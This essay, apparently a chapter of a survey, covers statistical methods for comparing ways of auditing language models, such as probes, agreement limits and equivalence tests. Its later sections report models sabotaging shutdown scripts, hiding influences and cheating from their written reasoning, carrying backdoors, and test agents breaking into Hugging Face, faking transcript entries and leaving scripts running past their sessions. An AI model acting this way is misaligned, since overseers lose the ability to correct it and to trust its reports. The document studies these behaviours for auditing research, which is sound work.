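No choice of weights can make up for a missing cue. In the study of faculty ratings, even weights fitted to the same students reached a correlation of only 0.54, which leaves 71 percent of the variance unexplained. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the main skill is choosing the right variables, because adding them up is then enough. The psychiatric data support this conclusion: equal weights on all 11 questionnaire scores gave a correlation of 0.34, while adding three scores and subtracting two gave 0.44, close to the 0.46 from fitted weights.

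In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would fail within three years. On average they were right about 74 percent of the firms. In other studies of the same task, fitted linear models classified about 78 percent of new cases correctly. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly, but someone had to know enough about business to calculate that ratio.

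Like the readers of case files in Meehl's book, doctors in a 1972 study recorded useful information but drew poor conclusions from it. They coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a fitted formula using the features they had coded did predict survival.

Language models can now supply cues as well. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar use a language model to propose yes-or-no rules about patients, such as whether lung function has fallen by at least 15 percent from its five-year best. A separate program tests the proposals on patient data and keeps a few, each worth one point. On eight clinical tasks, the resulting checklists predicted about as well as more flexible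 interpretable models.

### A probe with improper weights

A probe is also a weighted sum, with activations as its cues. The simplest way to train one is to average the activations for texts that have some property, average those for texts that lack it, and subtract. If these averages are μ_1 and μ_0, the weights are

w = μ_1 − μ_0

The fitted linear discriminant, which Dawes lists among the proper models, uses

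w = Σ⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0)

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the activations within each class. The class-average probe leaves out Σ⁻¹, so it ignores how the dimensions correlate. It is an improper linear model, except in the special case where the dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable within each class.

The probe's weights are unequal, however. With standardised cues, the difference between class averages is proportional to each cue's validity, so dimensions that separate the classes better get more weight. Weighting school grades and the aptitude test by their validities in the same way would give 0.441, almost exactly the best possible.

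The correlations that the class-average probe ignores can matter much more than this. Suppose one activation averages one standard deviation higher for false statements than for true ones, while a second has the same average for both. Within each class, the two have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text. The class-average probe gives the second activation a weight of zero. If the activations follow a normal distribution and the classes are equally common, it classifies 69 percent of statements correctly. The fitted discriminant subtracts 0.9 times the second activation from the first, which removes most of the variation they share, and classifies 87 percent correctly.

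The fitted discriminant needs a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer labelled texts than dimensions, the usual estimate has no inverse. By Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per cue, fitting the discriminant would take between 61,000 and 82,000 texts.

Ridge regression, which Newman recommends over ordinary fitting, adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. For a probe, this gives the weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0), where I is the identity matrix. When λ is close to zero, these are nearly the discriminant's weights, and as λ grows, their direction approaches that of the class-average probe. A researcher can use held-out texts to choose a value in between.

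Dawes's results do not guarantee that the class-average probe will do well. A psychologist can expect higher test scores to predict better grades before seeing any data, but nobody knows in advance whether each of 4,096 activations should get a positive or negative weight. The probe has to learn these signs from the labelled texts, and in a small sample it will get some wrong.

### When conditions change

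A researcher could also train a more flexible probe that detects curves, thresholds and combinations. Lin and colleagues analyse when such extra detail makes predictions worse in a new setting. They split the true relationship between cues and outcome into a linear part, ℓ, which is the same in both settings, and a nonlinear part, which is g_s in the training setting and g_t in the new one. The flexible model predicts with ℓ + g_s and the linear model with ℓ alone. If the cues have the same distribution in both settings, the flexible model's average squared error in the new setting exceeds the linear model's by

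‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩

where ‖g_s‖² is the average square of g_s and ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the two nonlinear parts. The linear model therefore wins when ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is less than half of ‖g_s‖². If a pattern has a strength of 1 in one hospital's records and 0.4 in another's, using it adds (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, to the error at the new hospital, while ignoring it adds only 0.4², or 0.16. At a strength of 0.6 the two figures swap, and the flexible model wins.

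This calculation assumes that both models have learned their rules perfectly. If the flexible model has more estimation error, as it often will with little data, a pattern must remain stronger at another hospital to be worth using. Testing on a random sample of the first hospital's records would not reveal the problem, because the pattern is at full strength there.

The advantage disappears if the linear relationship itself changes. If the false statements in a probe's training data happen to be longer than the true ones, a linear probe can learn to detect length. It will then fail on short lies, just as a more flexible probe would.

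## What would show that two methods match?

Goldberg and Dawes scored judges and formulas by how well their predictions correlated with an outcome. But a high correlation between two methods does not show that one can replace the other. Medical researchers often face this problem. A hospital that wants to replace an expensive instrument with a cheaper one needs to know how far apart their readings will be on the same patient.

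### Instruments that correlate and disagree

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters, one large and one small, that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives with both. The two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94, and on a graph they lay close to the line of exact agreement.

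The two statisticians then subtracted the small meter's reading from the large meter's for each person. The mean difference, d̄, measures bias, meaning a tendency for one meter to read higher than the other. It was only −2.1 litres per minute. The standard deviation of the differences, s, was 38.8. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of them lie between the limits of agreement:

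d̄ ± 1.96s

Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 to 2 and got limits of −79.7 and 75.5. For people whose readings were mostly between 400 and 660 litres per minute, the meters could therefore differ by nearly 80 in either direction, which is too much for clinical use. By contrast, a new device for measuring oxygen in the blood read 0.42 percentage points lower on average than the established one, with limits of agreement of −2.0 and 2.8. These differences were small enough that doctors could safely use the new device instead.

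Two methods can correlate highly and still disagree, partly because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a model's stated refusal rate is always half its true rate, the two correlate perfectly even though the stated rate is badly wrong. Correlation also rises with the variety of the sample. The two meters had a correlation of 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among the rest, but 0.94 for everyone together. A researcher could likewise raise the correlation between two tests for deception by including some models that lie constantly and others that hardly ever lie.

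### Rates and discoveries

Limits of agreement are useful when two methods estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model refuses each of 40 kinds of request. A researcher might estimate each refusal rate first by sampling 100 answers to that kind of request and counting the refusals, then from the model's activations. The researcher would subtract one estimate from the other for each kind of request, then calculate the mean and standard deviation of the 40 differences.

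The limits of agreement can't be narrower than the noise in the methods allows. If the true refusal rate is 30 percent, the standard error for 100 answers is 4.6 points, and the difference between two such samples has a standard deviation of 4.6 × √2, or 6.5 points. Counting refusals in both samples would therefore give limits of about ±13 points, even though the method is the same. With 1,000 answers in each sample, the limits would be ±4 points. If the old method is very noisy, even a perfect new one will disagree with it. Bland and Altman recommend repeating each measurement for this reason.

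They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings, to check whether disagreement grows with the quantity being measured. For refusal rates it usually will, at least up to 50 percent. At a true rate of 2 percent, the standard error for 100 answers is only 1.4 percentage points, so limits calculated from all 40 kinds of request would be far too wide for requests the model rarely refuses.

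Limits of agreement don't suit an audit that either finds a hidden behaviour or misses it. The difference between two methods is then always −1, 0 or 1, so a range around the mean difference isn't very informative. Counting how often the methods agree is no better when the behaviour is rare. If two methods each flag 2 models in 100, and never the same ones, they still agree on the other 96. The useful figures are how many behaviours both methods find, how many each finds alone and how many both miss.

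### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A small study may miss even a large difference between two methods, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good, though researchers often conclude that it does. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although its planners had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference that the planners considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart.

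Researchers often treat the failure to find a significant difference as evidence of equivalence. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 67 percent based the claim of equivalence on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23 percent used an appropriate test with a margin set in advance.

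That margin, the equivalence margin Δ, is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that only an infinite sample could show that two treatments are exactly equal, so some margin is necessary. An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +Δ or more and the other to rule out a difference of −Δ or less. Both succeed at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. A non-inferiority test rules out only that the new method is worse by Δ or more. This is usually enough when the new method is easier to use, since nobody would object if it turned out to be better.

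Suppose that researchers plant 50 different behaviours, each in its own model, and allow questioning to be up to 10 points worse than looking inside. Both methods find 18 of the behaviours. Looking inside finds another 12 that questioning misses, and questioning finds 10 that looking inside misses. The success rates are 60 and 56 percent, a difference of 4 points. If b and c are the numbers that only one method finds, and n is the number of behaviours, the standard error of the difference is

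√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is √21.92/50, or 9.4 points. The 90 percent interval runs from −11 to 19 points. Questioning might be much worse or somewhat better, so the study is inconclusive.

With 500 behaviours and the same proportions, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the interval would run from −1 to 9. The whole interval is within the margin, so questioning would count as a match. A conventional test would find no significant difference in either study.

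Showing a match takes a lot of data. If q is the share of behaviours that only one method finds and δ is how much worse questioning really is, an 80 percent chance of showing non-inferiority requires roughly

n = 6.2 × (q − δ²) / (Δ − δ)²

where 6.2 is (1.64 + 0.84)², from the 5 percent error rate and the 80 percent chance of success. In the example q is 0.44. If the methods are truly equal, the researchers need about 270 behaviours, and with a margin of 5 points they need about 1,090. If questioning is really 4 points worse, they need about 750 even with the margin of 10. The 56 model organisms that Sheshadri and colleagues built would give an interval of about 15 points on either side of the observed difference, even if every one had a behaviour of its own.

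With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups' average moods differ by 0.32 on a rating scale, and the researchers consider any difference under 0.5 unimportant. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive, but with 200 per group and the same averages, the difference is significantly greater than zero and significantly smaller than 0.5.

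### Choosing the margin

Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that the data happen to satisfy. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how much worse a new treatment could be than the established one and still be acceptable given its benefits, such as lower cost. For a language model, the answer depends on the consequences of a miss. An auditor might accept a 10-point margin when looking for stylistic quirks but not when looking for sabotage.

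A common guideline in medicine also ties the margin to what the established treatment achieves. Researchers take the confidence interval for the treatment's advantage over a placebo and set the margin at no more than half the interval's lower end. Suppose auditors with tools for looking inside a model have been shown to find between 12 and 28 points more behaviours than auditors with no tools. The margin should then be at most 6 points. With a margin of 10, a method could pass even if it lost nearly all of the tools' advantage.

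This guideline relies on the established method working. Questioning and looking inside match perfectly if neither finds anything, or if the behaviours are so obvious that both find everything. Axelsson warns that treatments also look alike when they are delivered badly, so carelessness can help researchers who hope to show a match. For example, a poorly trained SAE and a few careless prompts might well perform equally.

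Small losses can accumulate if researchers compare each new method only with the previous one. With a margin of 10 points, a method that finds 52 percent of behaviours may pass as a match for one that finds 60 percent. A third method that finds 44 percent may then pass as a match for the one that finds 52 percent, although it is 16 points worse than the original. Comparing every new method with the best established one is safer.

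### What a tool adds

A method that can't replace questioning may still be worth using alongside it. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new source of evidence improves prediction beyond the evidence they already have. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the concept to Lee Sechrest. He proposed in 1963 that a psychological test for practical use should improve on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and preferably on cheaper tests as well, rather than only on chance. Meehl had argued in 1959 that it also matters whether the improvement leads to better treatment.

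Psychologists usually measure the improvement by predicting the outcome from the evidence that is easier to get, then adding the new test and seeing how much more of the variance they can explain. In an example from Hunsley and Meyer, test A explains 15 percent of the variance alone, test B explains 20 percent, and the two together explain 24 percent. Adding B to A therefore explains 9 more percentage points, less than half of what B explains alone, and adding A to B explains only 4 more.

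For two sources of evidence, the added contribution of A is

(r_A − r_B·r_AB) / √(1 − r_AB²)

where r_A and r_B are their correlations with the outcome and r_AB is their correlation with each other. The square of this quantity is the extra variance explained. Suppose that a model's answers correlate 0.6 with how often it misbehaves, a probe's readings correlate 0.48 with it, and the answers and readings correlate 0.8 with each other. The probe then adds 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.8, which is zero. It would look useful in a paper that tested it alone, but anyone who had asked the model would learn nothing more from it about the misbehaviour. The reverse also happens. A measurement that is useless alone can add a lot, as when an activation unrelated to truth improves a probe by cancelling the noise in another activation.

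Several studies have applied this test to more expensive evidence. A 1984 review by Howard Garb found that clinicians judged no better with both videotapes and transcripts of interviews than with the transcripts alone. But in a 1981 experiment, six trainee doctors diagnosed 13 patients more accurately when they had a personality questionnaire as well as the medical records. Goldberg later wrote free versions of several commercial personality tests to challenge the companies that sold them, and early evidence showed no clear advantage for the paid versions.

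A new measurement can also seem to add information only because the old one was noisy. Suppose that half the variance in a model's answers reflects a real tendency and half is noise, and that a probe measures the same tendency with independent noise of the same size. Averaging the two raises the correlation with the tendency from 0.71 to 0.82. Asking the model a second time would raise it by the same amount if the noise in the two sets of answers were independent. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that unreliable measurements lead to very high rates of false claims of incremental validity. The rates are highest in large samples, in some cases close to 100 percent, because a large sample makes even a spurious improvement statistically significant. A fair test of a white-box tool would therefore compare its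 gain with the gain from putting the same effort into further questioning.

Even a real improvement may disappear in practice. Researchers normally calculate the improvement with fitted weights, but *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) found settings in which adding a second predictor did not help, or made predictions worse, when both predictors had equal weight. Internals can add only the information about the behaviour that the answers lack, and an auditor may fail to use it.

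### Finding the same number but not the same ones

Two methods can have identical success rates and still be poor substitutes for each other. If questioning and looking inside each find 60 of 100 planted behaviours, the total depends on how far their successes overlap:

| Successes | Both methods find | Only one finds | At least one finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Are independent | 36 | 48 | 84 |
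| Overlap as little as possible | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The total is 60 + 60 minus the number that both methods find. Each method misses 40 percent of the behaviours, so if their successes are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. An equivalence test on success rates would show a difference of zero in every row. But the number of extra behaviours that an auditor who already questions models would find by also looking inside is zero in the top row, 24 in the middle row and 40 in the bottom row.

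The auditor should also find out how much a second round of questioning would gain. Suppose there are 100 behaviours and questioning always finds 50, finds another 20 half the time and never finds the remaining 30. One round then finds 60 on average, and a second would raise the total only to 65, so it would be impressive if looking inside raised it to 84. But if each round has a 60 percent chance of finding each behaviour, a second round would also raise the total to 84, and looking inside would offer no advantage over asking again.

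Using both methods can also produce more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless models, an auditor who acts on a warning from either one will wrongly flag between 5 and 10.

### When nobody knows the truth

So far the researchers have known which behaviours were there to find. Often they do not, and can only compare one method with another. Bland and Altman distinguish this from calibration, in which a researcher checks an instrument against a known quantity. Neither of their meters gave a definitely correct reading, so when the two differed greatly, at least one was wrong, but the researchers could not tell which. Repeated readings can help a little by showing which instrument is noisier, although an instrument can give consistent readings that are wrong. *To have value, comparisons of high-throughput phenotyping methods need statistical tests* later analysed both readings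 from each meter and found no sign that either meter varied more than the other.

Suppose two methods classify 100 models as deceptive or honest and agree on 82 of them. If their errors are independent, each could be right 90 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. One could also be right every time and the other 82 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes, all 82 shared verdicts could be wrong.

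A comparison that treats the white-box result as the truth, or reference standard, because it seems closer to the source of the model's behaviour can never show that questioning is more accurate. If the white-box tool is right about 80 models in 100, a perfect questioner would score only 80 percent, and any behaviour that questioning found and the tool missed would count as a false alarm.

Whether a better standard exists depends on what the researcher wants to know. To check predictions of a model's outputs, the researcher can run the model on new inputs. To check claims about hidden tendencies, the researcher can use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have particular tendencies. However, training may also have side effects that the trainers didn't intend, and an auditor who correctly reports one will be marked wrong if the findings are scored only against the intended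 tendencies. For claims about mechanisms, the best available check is usually to change the suspected part of the computation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

The standard must also be independent of the methods under test. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of teachers who rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' intelligence test scores. The scores will seem to predict the ratings very well, and will have an unfair advantage over any test whose results the teachers did not see. Questioning would gain the same advantage if researchers used a model's own explanations to decide which behaviours were real, and SAE features would gain it if researchers consulted them while setting the standard.

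### Many runs, few behaviours

The calculations for 500 behaviours assumed 500 different ones. It is much easier to plant 10 behaviours and run each method 50 times on each, but runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. Veterinary researchers have the same difficulty with cows, because animals in one herd share their feed, housing and infections. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

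D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of animals from each herd, or runs on each behaviour, and ρ measures how similar results from the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of runs by D gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same amount of information.

If ρ is 0.5 for the difference between the two methods, 50 runs on each of 10 behaviours give a design effect of 25.5, so the 500 runs are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. In the earlier example, the interval for the difference between questioning and looking inside would run from about −21 to 29 points instead of −1 to 9. More runs on the same 10 behaviours would hardly help, because they can never be equivalent to more than 10/0.5, or 20, independent runs. Spreading the 500 runs over 100 behaviours, five runs each, would make them equivalent to about 167 independent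 runs.

Model organisms may all come from one original model or one training recipe, and a method may work on all of them because of a quirk they share. Planting more behaviours with the same recipe would not expose this, so researchers also need to vary the recipe and the original model.

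## When does a model's account of its own behaviour hold up?

A language model can give an account of its behaviour by answering a question or by writing out its reasoning before it acts. Both kinds of account are easy to get, but a researcher then has to find out whether they are true. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind did this for a model that seemed to resist being shut down, without examining its activations.

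### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown script to finish a task. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model fetches maths problems by typing a command and must submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it sees a warning that the next request will shut the machine down. A model that complies makes that request immediately and loses the chance to submit its answers.

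Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. Usually it did something else first, such as submitting early, saving its results or reading the shutdown script. When the user told the model in the first message that it might be shut down and must allow this, compliance rose to 84 percent. In some of the remaining runs, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

The researchers then read Gemini's reasoning. Whenever the model disobeyed the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. In 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without the advance instruction and 89 percent of those with it, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

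Gemini's reasoning suggested that it was unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow, but this wasn't proof, because a model that valued its own survival might also write about unfinished work. So the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and did so again when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each version. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 percent.

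Moving the shutdown to the end is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, since it removes the conflict but still shuts the model down. The clarified prompt is weaker evidence, because a model might prefer to keep running and still obey a clear order. The new prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore come from clarifying the procedure rather than the priorities.

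Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports a small replication with Palisade's code. The model o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, although a true rate of 2 percent could easily produce no cases in 100 runs.

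A reader of the original post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown so it can finish its task is following the logic safety researchers have long worried about, and that its obedience to an explicit order shows only that the order outweighs that logic for now. One of the researchers replied that a goal the user sets and can override is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task. The experiments support the researchers' explanation of the resistance in this test, but can't show how a model trained to pursue goals more persistently would respond to the same clear instruction. The researchers also do not rule out a mild preference for survival, even in Gemini.

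### When there are several motives

Gemini's resistance had one main cause, which a single change could remove. *Model Incrimination* (2026) applies a two-step protocol, which starts by generating hypotheses, to six settings in which models behave suspiciously. Aditya and Gerson's *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026) reports investigations of this kind that used only black-box methods. One of them shows how much harder it is to investigate a model's behaviour when the model has several motives.

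The model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs with this review and in none with an innocuous one.

Kimi's reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation, often several of them together. Aditya and Gerson removed the material behind each motive in turn. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65 to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Ethics was not the motive that appeared most often in the reasoning, so counting mentions would have ranked the motives in the wrong order.

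Kimi's disclosures seemed to depend on the recipient's financial stake in the company as well as on ethics. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88 percent of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 29 percent when it was going to a reporter and 23 percent when it was going to a regulator. Concern for human rights alone would give Kimi little reason to tell the board more often than the regulator.

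Changing one thing at a time can hide a motive. Suppose a model issues a warning whenever it has either an ethical or a legal reason. Removing either reason alone changes nothing, because the other remains, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Something similar happened with Kimi. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent once other motives were gone. Aditya and Gerson could bring it down to about 3 percent only by removing several motives together. They also warn that an edit to a prompt may change more than the researcher intended.

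### Can models predict and describe themselves?

A model's account would be especially valuable if it drew on information that outsiders lacked. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by training models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so it should have done at least as well if both models had only the information in those records.

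In another experiment, the researchers trained a model further to change its behaviour, and its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. The models did not predict themselves well on more complex tasks, such as writing a longer text, or on tasks that differed from those in training.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's, but they did not. The results may differ because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song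 and colleagues only prompted theirs.

Models can also describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of choosing the riskier of two options, without any mention of risk. When asked to describe itself, the model used words such as "bold". Models trained to write insecure code also reported doing so. Some of the models had a backdoor, meaning they behaved differently when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but when asked directly, they could not normally say what the trigger was.

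Training may help models describe more of what they have learned. To build the introspection adapters described earlier, Shenoy and colleagues made many versions of one model, each with a different implanted behaviour, and trained the adapters on these models and descriptions of their behaviours. Such adapters are needed because models cannot already report everything they have learned.

In a more direct test in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added steering vectors for particular concepts to Claude's activations, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. That is too often to be luck, given how many concepts it could have named, but an auditor relying on such reports would miss most of what was there.

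### Influences that models do not mention

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions. In this test and a similar one in which the user suggested an answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the influence.

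Models trained to reason at length do better, but still often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming to give the correct answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Anthropic also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

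Models often don't mention a hint they used, perhaps because it is easy to use one without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks they couldn't complete without writing out intermediate steps. This made it much harder for the models to hide what they were doing. Written reasoning should therefore be better evidence about a long plan than about a slight bias. For example, a monitor might read how an agent intends to break into a server, but not learn that the order of the options it was given affected its choice.

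Training can also remove evidence from what a model writes. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop writing about cheating, but often kept cheating.

### A correct answer by another method

Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the one, described earlier, was wrong even though nobody had given it a hint or any obvious reason to conceal its method. Claude had described how people add. Anthropic suggested that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

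Claude's schoolbook account of how it adds also predicts its correct answers, because any correct method gives the same sum, so only mistakes could show that the account is wrong. A pupil who forgets to carry the one when adding 36 and 59 gets 85, which is ten too low, but can't make this mistake with 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. Claude actually combines an estimate with an exact last digit, so a poor estimate might give 85 or 105 for 36 + 59, and might also make the answer to 32 + 54 wrong by ten. A pattern of such mistakes would be evidence against the schoolbook account, even if nobody examined the activations. If a model makes no mistakes, researchers would have to intervene on its internals to test its account.

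### Do explanations help anyone predict behaviour?

An explanation that names the wrong mechanism can still help people predict a model's behaviour, but only if it tells them something they could not work out from examples. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, tested this with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and seeking power. They avoided questions with objectively correct answers because an explanation of calculus, for example, could help predict a model's answers to calculus questions without containing any information about the model.

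The study tested two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 predicted the probability that the model would answer yes to each new question. To make each prediction, GPT-4 received the model's answers to the ten most similar earlier questions, either alone or with explanations of those answers. It never received an explanation of the answer it had to predict, since that might have given the answer away. The new questions also contained details absent from the earlier ones, so copying the closest example would not be enough.

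Two kinds of explanation used only the models' outputs. One was the model's own account of its reasoning, and the other was a similar question that it had answered differently. The remaining two used its internals. One relied on attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each word when it updates its numbers for another, and the other on a form of gradient attribution. Mills and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

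y·log(y/p) + (1 − y)·log((1 − y)/(1 − p))

Here y is the model's probability of saying yes and p is GPT-4's prediction. The error is zero when y and p are equal, and about 0.08 when y is 0.7 and p is 0.5.

Averaged over the topics, none of the four kinds of explanation did better than the examples alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's own explanations lowered the error from 0.09 to 0.07 on questions about who was to blame in a personal dispute, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.13 on hiring decisions. GPT-4's predictions did improve when the researchers supplied explanations they knew to be true, so it was able to use good explanations.

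This test measured incremental validity, meaning whether the explanations helped GPT-4 beyond the ten real answers it was also given. They might have helped more if GPT-4 had seen no answers. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so we can't infer much from the result about how well a model of 2026 can explain itself. But the two methods that used internals were no more helpful than the two that did not, so access to a model's internals does not guarantee a useful explanation.

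A model's explanation can be useful even if the auditor doesn't take it as true. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied text classifiers with a hidden trigger that makes them output a label chosen by an attacker. The auditor asks for a label and a short reason, then checks how much of the reason's wording comes from the input text. If the trigger has forced the label, the reason often has unusually little to do with the text. On two 7-billion-parameter models, five data sets and four kinds of attack, this check detected triggered inputs better than every other method tested. It was much less reliable when the attacker had also trained the classifier to give convincing reasons, and a more elaborate check only partly fixed this.

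### The conditions for trusting an account

A model's account is most likely to be right if the model has the relevant information at the time, can put it into words and has not been trained to misstate it. Claude's explanation of how it adds probably fails because the process that writes the explanation has no access to the process that adds. The models with backdoors had learned to respond to the trigger but could not name it. OpenAI's programming model could describe its cheating until training penalised it for doing so. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to explain themselves falsely or to deny what they do.

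As far as anyone can tell, Gemini's account of the shutdown met all of these conditions. The conflict was in the prompt, where the model could read it, and was easy to describe. But the researchers could not be sure of this from the account alone and needed the changed prompts to check it.

Such a check is not always possible. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their task was to attack pieces of software and retrieve a secret code from each, but some targets could not be attacked in the required way. The agents had worked out how to calculate the codes, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked,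 and less to steal solutions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, inferred these motives from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about 5 percent of the agents involved were copies of that model. The analysis found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

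The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. In about 7 percent of them, agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command when the computer had run another. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it. They also wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, which they would probably not have done if they had been trying to look innocent.

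The agents' actions support the same conclusion. Some set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after their own runs had ended. This put their tasks at risk and brought them no benefit, so it is hard to explain unless they wanted to know how the scorer worked. The scripts are weaker evidence about why any particular agent joined the attack on Hugging Face, since an agent could be interested in the scorer and still join mainly because the others had.

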